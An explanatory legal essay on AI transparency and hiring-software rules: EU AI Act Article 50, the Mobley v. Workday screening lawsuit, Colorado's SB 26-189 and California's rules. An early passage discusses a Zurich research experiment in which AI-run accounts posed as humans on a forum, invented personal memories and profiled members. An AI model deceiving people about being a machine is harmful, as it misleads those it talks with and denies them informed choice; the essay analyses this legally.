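| What the AI does | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
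|---|---|---|---|
| Interacts directly with people | Provider | Design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI | It is obvious |
| Generates or alters text, images, audio or video | Provider | Add a machine-readable mark | Standard editing, or no substantial change |
| Recognises emotions or sorts people by bodily features | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it | None beyond law enforcement |
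| Produces deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video | Deployer | Disclose that the content is artificial | Lighter rules for art and satire |
| Writes published text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that the text is artificial | A human reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility |

Each duty also exempts law enforcement uses that the law permits. People must get the information by their first interaction or exposure, and a line in the terms of use is not enough. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Smaller companies face the lower of the two limits.

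Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, kept that date but gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties.

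### Whether Article 50 would have covered the experiment

The experiment ended long before these duties applied. If a Swiss team repeated it today, being outside the EU probably wouldn't exempt them, because the Act also covers people and organisations outside the EU whose AI output is used there, and the researchers could expect people in the EU to read an international forum.

The accounts also seem to be what the article is meant to cover, since the European Commission lists bots on social networks among the systems that must identify themselves. No notice is necessary when humans properly review and send a message as the main participants in the conversation. The team's review of the comments seems to fall short of this exception, because the software wrote the replies and a researcher only screened them for harm.

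Human review would not have exempted the comments from the rule on published text either. The exception for reviewed text requires at least a check of the facts, and no one could have verified an invented survivor's memories. It also requires that a named person or body, whom readers can easily find, hold editorial responsibility.

Yet the experiment would probably have been exempt from these rules. The AI Act excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with their output. In its guidelines, the Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation, where researchers don't have to tell participants which one they are talking to. The Zurich team used commercial models but built the system around them for research. The guidelines are not binding, and the CJEU could interpret the exclusion more narrowly,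 but they give regulators little reason to pursue such a case.

A company that used the same accounts to promote a product, or a consultancy that used them in an election campaign, could not rely on this exclusion. Article 50 would therefore apply to the misuse the researchers warned about, but it could be enforced only if someone noticed the misuse.

The exclusion is defensible because some questions about deception are impossible to study openly. It leaves research ethics and data protection law to protect the participants, but the ethics committee in Zurich could only give advice. Lawmakers could close the gap by limiting the exclusion to studies that have binding approval from an ethics committee and a plan for informing participants afterwards.

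Applying Article 50 in full would have let the members choose whether to keep arguing with a machine, but not whether to take part in an experiment. They could not have learned from an "AI-generated" label that the reply was part of an experiment or that another model had profiled them.

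## Hiring software under the EU AI Act and Colorado's law

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through recruitment software made by the American company Workday and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this, and no court has ruled on the claim. *Mobley v. Workday* tests how far laws written for human employers apply to the companies that sell them software. The European Union and Colorado have both passed laws aimed at such software, but as of early December 2026, neither law's main duties for hiring tools have taken effect.

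### How screening software turns people down

An applicant who clicks on a job advert lands on a Workday page and uploads a CV. A feature called Candidate Skills Match compares the skills it finds in the advert and the application, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The lawsuit also challenges Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch, which points recruiters to past applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and the company says each one decides whether to switch these features on.

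Software that ranks applicants can effectively reject people even if it has no rule for rejecting them. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 40 highest-ranked applications, the person ranked 41st gets the same result as if the software had rejected her.

A tool can also disadvantage a group even if it has no field for age or race. Mobley's CV gave 1995 as his graduation year and named Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools were trained on biased data, including data on employers' existing staff, and penalize applicants for gaps in their work history, which may be due to illness.

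### What a rejected applicant can know

Mobley's best clue was the timing of a rejection email, which arrived at 1:50 a.m. after he applied for a customer service job at 12:55 a.m. It is reasonable to infer that no recruiter read that application, but not that AI did. An employer can use software without machine learning to immediately reject everyone who ticks "no" beside a required licence.

The number of rejections is also weaker evidence of bias than it looks. If a qualified person has a 5 percent chance of an interview from each application, only about 0.6 percent of such people would get no interviews from 100 applications by chance (0.95 to the power of 100). If the chance is 2 percent, about 13 percent would. Mobley's record was enough to let the case go ahead, but proving bias will require data on many applicants.

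Applicants can't see their grades or find out whether the employer turned grading on. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that few applicants have sued, although surveys find that over 80 percent of American employers use AI in hiring. Experts told Reuters this is because many applicants don't know about the software and such cases are complicated.

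Workday now relies on this ignorance in its defence. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, and the company argues that "there is no evidence" its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of them. It adds that claimants report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from the nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because people join such a lawsuit after being rejected and would report rejections from both groups whether or not the software made rejection more likely.

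The first point is stronger, because plaintiffs must eventually show that the practice affected them. But Workday hosts the applications, and it has told the court that it can look up a person's Candidate Skills Match grade if the employer consents.

### Whether the vendor is the employer's agent

American laws against job discrimination apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Workday calls itself a software vendor that makes no hiring decisions. The German credit agency SCHUFA similarly argued that only the banks made decisions about loans.

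In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers have handed it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates. By contrast, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet program is not an agent, because the program played no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do play a part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

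Lin also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who use the tool don't know this, so they have not discriminated on purpose. If the law doesn't cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination, even though the vendor intended it.

That gap does not exist for the claims that survived in Mobley's case. Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let him continue with disparate impact, where a practice harms a protected group more than others, regardless of intent. Employers can be liable for disparate impact too, so Workday can fairly say that applicants already have someone to sue. But in practice, Mobley would have needed over 100 lawsuits, each against an employer that had seen one application from him. Only the vendor has data on how the same tool treated people across thousands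 of employers.

The judge assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, as judges do at that stage. Mobley still has to prove that employers delegated the screening.

### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people aged 40 and over can choose to join. Workday had objected that hundreds of millions of people might be eligible, because employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period covered. Lin replied in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that the scale of the alleged discrimination is no reason to leave the people affected uninformed. Workday also denied making recommendations, but Lin thought that someone graded "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if the software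 cannot reject anybody by itself.

The plaintiffs have since won most of the preliminary disputes:

- In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants, and not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive reported. Bussing (2026), in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought that the order changed little.
- On 22 June, she ruled that California's discrimination law can cover applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its Californian headquarters. She also kept the claim about gaps in work histories, but dismissed one on behalf of Asian American applicants for procedural reasons.
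- On 6 July, she refused to let Workday appeal early against the March ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On 29 May, a magistrate judge ruled that the plaintiffs could not have the results of Workday's own bias tests. The judge found the results protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Three weeks later, Workday told Reuters that its tools look "only at job qualifications" and that it rigorously tests them to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but the applicants can't check whether this is true.

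On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse to certify classes for the race, sex, age and disability claims. It argues that its features came from two different companies, that customers configure them differently, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation. The data the plaintiffs had obtained contained no ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. In January, she told the plaintiffs' lawyers that the evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel". If she grants Workday's motions, the applicants could continue individually, but few could afford to.

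### What the AI Act requires of hiring tools

Under the EU's AI Act, Workday would have its own duties as the provider of the system, whether or not it is anybody's agent. The Act imposes its strictest duties on systems with uses it lists as "high-risk", including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. It exempts tools that only do minor preparatory work, unless they profile people, so a program that grades applicants will rarely be exempt.

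Before selling such a system, the provider must assess its risks, examine the training data for bias, document how it works and write instructions for employers. In hiring, the provider generally certifies its own compliance, so no outsider has to check the tool before it goes on sale. But a regulator can later demand the documents, a kind of evidence Mobley's lawyers could not get.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, notice when something has gone wrong, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. It does not require anyone to approve each rejection. Under Article 14, an employer could let the software reject applicants and have an employee review the totals afterwards, though Article 22 of the GDPR may forbid this.

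Under Article 26, the employer, as the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if it appears to be dangerous. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. These duties cover much of what a reviewer needs, but the Act sets no minimum time per case, and the experiments on human review suggest that trained people with authority still miss a lot.

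Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a system. The assessment must describe whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The requirement applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A supermarket that uses AI to screen applicants for cashier jobs therefore doesn't have to write an assessment, though a city using the same tool to hire a caseworker does.

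Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to get "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision only has to be based on the system's output. Unlike the Uber drivers under the GDPR, applicants do not have to show that software decided alone.

Applicants will have to wait for all this. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems:

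| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the same category of high-risk systems, so it will probably be of little use before December 2027 either. A hiring tool already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for public authorities. Vendors therefore have a reason to release their products early and describe every later change as minor.

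### What Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 requires

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, in areas that include jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and public benefits.

The bill covers software that processes personal data to produce an output such as a score, ranking or recommendation, if that output "materially influences" a decision. To do so, the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or narrowing the choice. Purely clerical uses don't count. If a recruiter reads only the 40 highest-ranked applications, the software meets this test even though the recruiter chooses freely among them.

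The bill gives applicants four things:

- **Notice.** Before using the software, the employer must say clearly that it does so. A prominent link near the application form is enough.
- **Explanation.** Within 30 days of turning someone down, the employer must describe the decision and the software's role in it in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the product's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data it used.
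- **Correction.** The applicant can have wrong facts corrected, but not "opinions, predictions, scores".
- **Human review.** The applicant can ask a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The bill's definition of human review is unusually good. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the result, be trained for the task, look at the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". The reviewer must also know the system's limits and the main factors behind the result. The only thing missing is a requirement that the reviewer have enough time. The bill also does not expressly entitle the applicant to know those main factors, even though the applicant would have the most use for them.

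Colorado's bill lets employers withhold trade secrets if they tell the applicant that they are doing so. EU courts require an authority to weigh the claim to secrecy first, but the bill provides no procedure for this.

The bill has wide exclusions. It does not cover technologies used for fraud prevention, so a city could argue that the risk score in the rent example falls outside it. It also excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. Health insurers and hospitals are largely exempt except when they hire people, and Colorado regulates insurers' algorithms separately.

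The bill is clearer than federal law on the question in Mobley's case. Someone who sues under Colorado's discrimination laws can hold the developer liable as well as the employer, each in proportion to its fault, if the employer used the tool as the developer intended. Neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

### What the new bill dropped

The bill replaced the Colorado AI Act of 2024, the first broad state law on AI in the United States. That act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the legislature postponed it to June 2026 and then repealed it before it took effect.

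| | 2024 act | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Reporting discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Role that brings software under the law | "Substantial factor" | More than a trivial factor |
| Explanation after a refusal | Principal reasons, and the software's part | The decision, and the software's part |
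| Contracts that shift liability | Allowed | Void if they cover a company's own discrimination |

*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, stresses that the bill covers more uses than the act did and removes exemptions for banks. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, objects that the bill still exempts many organisations likely to use such software. Both are right, since the bill covers more uses in lending and hiring but still leaves out large parts of health care and insurance.

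### The legal challenge and the missing rules

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued in April 2026 to stop the 2024 act. It argued that the rules on algorithmic discrimination violated free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. The state agreed to hold off, and on 27 April a federal court froze enforcement, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

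The freeze also covers any law passed in the same session to replace the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that xAI had until 11 June to file a new motion, and that the attorney general may not pursue violations that occur before the fifteenth day after a ruling on that motion. If the motion is still pending in January, the bill could take effect without anyone enforcing it. EPIC thinks the repeal may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, because the disputed provisions are mostly gone.

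The attorney general must also adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027, after taking written comments and holding at least one public hearing, and may adopt rules on what "materially influence" means. The deadline is the day the bill takes effect, so employers might not learn what a proper explanation looks like until the day they must start providing them.

### One overnight rejection under both laws

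In March 2028, a woman applies for an accounting job at a private company at 11 p.m. The company uses a ranking tool recent enough for the AI Act to cover it. The tool misreads the dates on her CV and counts eight years of experience as eight months. It grades her "low", and at 1 a.m. the company's software sends her a rejection that no employee has seen.

| | In the EU | In Colorado |
|---|---|---|
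| Notice | The employer tells her that it uses a high-risk AI system on applicants | Before the decision, the employer tells her that it uses such a tool, perhaps through a link by the form |
| At 1 a.m. | A rejection, with no explanation required by the AI Act | A rejection; the explanation can follow later |
| Within 30 days | Nothing more under the AI Act unless she asks | The employer describes the decision, the tool's role and her rights |
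| If she asks for more | The employer explains the tool's role and the main elements of the decision | The employer names the tool, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of data |
| Correcting the dates | Yes, under the GDPR | Yes, but not the grade itself |
| Human review | Yes, under the GDPR, because software decided alone | Yes, if commercially reasonable |
| If the employer refuses | She can complain to regulators, or sue under the GDPR | She can complain to the attorney general, but can't sue under this bill |

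All of this information comes from the employer. The vendor has no direct obligation to the applicant in the EU or Colorado, but it must give the employer the information the employer needs.

The applicant needs to learn that the tool counted eight months of experience. In the EU, the explanation of "the main elements of the decision" should include her supposed lack of experience, and she would spot the mistake at once. But the AI Act sets no deadline for this explanation. In Colorado she is sure to get a letter, but it might say only that a tool compared the work history in her CV with the advert. She would then have to request her data and find the error herself.

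If the Colorado letter arrives on day 30 and the review takes two weeks, she gets her answer after more than six weeks. Neither law requires the employer to keep the position open, so the job may be gone by then. A successful review might get her an interview for the next vacancy.

Suppose instead that a recruiter sends the rejection after reading only the 40 highest-ranked applications. Colorado's rules still apply, because the ranking affected the outcome, and so does Article 86 of the EU AI Act. Her right to human intervention under the GDPR is less certain, because she may first have to argue that the employer drew strongly on the ranking.

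### Duties before use and rights after a decision

The AI Act and Colorado's bill catch different mistakes because the Act is mostly meant to make the system safe before anyone uses it, while the bill mostly gives the individual a way to respond afterwards.

If a hiring tool advances 40 percent of younger applicants but only 30 percent of equally qualified people over 40, it rejects 7,000 of every 10,000 older applicants. About 1,000 of them would have advanced at the younger group's rate, but none of the 7,000 can tell from a rejection letter whether they are among the 1,000. If 2 percent of those rejected ask for a review, a recruiter sees 140 files, of which about 20 belong to people rejected because of the bias. Even flawless reviews would leave about 980 without a remedy. Testing the tool before use could reveal the ten-point gap in an afternoon, provided the tester has data on age.

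A tool that reads dates correctly 999 times out of 1,000 would pass any sensible test, so testing would not have stopped it from rejecting the accountant over a misread date. Only someone who knows her history can see the error, so she needs an explanation and a person to complain to.

Colorado gave up the half of its 2024 act that was more useful against discrimination. The EU kept both kinds of protection but delayed them, and it does not require most private employers to carry out the impact assessment.

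Goodwin argues that much of the testing will happen in Colorado even without a legal duty, because companies that can't shift liability onto each other will test their tools and keep records to prove that they took care. This is plausible for a large vendor that could face many lawsuits. But the Workday ruling on privilege shows how companies can test for bias without letting applicants see the results, and a company that expects few lawsuits may not test at all. A duty to test would at least apply to that company.

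### California's third design

California's privacy agency has adopted rules on automated decisions, and businesses must follow them from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and health care, but only when software replaces or substantially replaces a human in making the decision. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

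This threshold is higher than Colorado's and closer to the one in Article 22 of the GDPR. It gives employers a reason to provide real human review from the start, which is arguably what applicants want most. A recruiter who reads 40 of 400 files may meet the threshold for those 40, but the other 360 applicants seem to have had no human involvement.

Where California's rules apply, the business must explain the tool before using it, and people can ask afterwards about its logic and how it produced their result. The rules are distinctive in letting people opt out before the tool produces a score. Two exceptions weaken this right for job applicants. An employer need not offer an opt-out if applicants can appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision. It also need not offer one if it uses the tool only to judge applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose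 and does not unlawfully discriminate. Businesses must also write a risk assessment, a requirement similar to one Colorado dropped.

The opt-out also has a practical weakness. An applicant who refuses the tool may worry that the recruiter will read her file last or wonder what she is hiding. She also has to decide before she knows whether the tool would have helped her.

Separate California rules on employment discrimination, in effect since October 2025, clarify that a company that screens applicants for an employer can be the employer's agent, even if it does the screening with software. Evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, also counts in discrimination cases, so a vendor that wants credit for its tests will have to disclose them.

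### Objections from industry and civil society

Companies called Colorado's 2024 act too complicated and expensive, and Governor Polis warned of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it. These objections are fair for small employers, since a firm with 60 applicants a year has too little data to tell whether its tool disadvantages older people or the results are due to chance. But that is a reason to make the vendor do the testing, as the EU AI Act mostly does, because the vendor can combine data from thousands of customers.

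The work that individual rights create for employers is easier to estimate. If a company turns down 5,000 people a year and 2 percent ask for a 20-minute review, the reviews take about 33 hours, or one recruiter's working week. An employer would need a very good explanation for calling this commercially unreasonable.

Vendors also object to being liable for tools that customers configure themselves. Workday makes this argument in court, and it is fair when an employer deliberately sets a discriminatory rule. Colorado's division of fault addresses the objection reasonably well, because the developer is liable only for intended uses. It protects the developer less when the bias is in a grade that the customer can switch on but not change.

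Civil society groups make nearly the opposite complaint. EPIC regrets the loss of the duty of care and the impact assessments, and points out that people can't sue when a company ignores their new rights. Supporters of the bill can reply that existing laws still let people sue for discrimination. But an applicant who never gets the required explanation may not learn enough to sue, and her only recourse is the attorney general.

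Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking it to court, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two fifths of one full-time employee's time.
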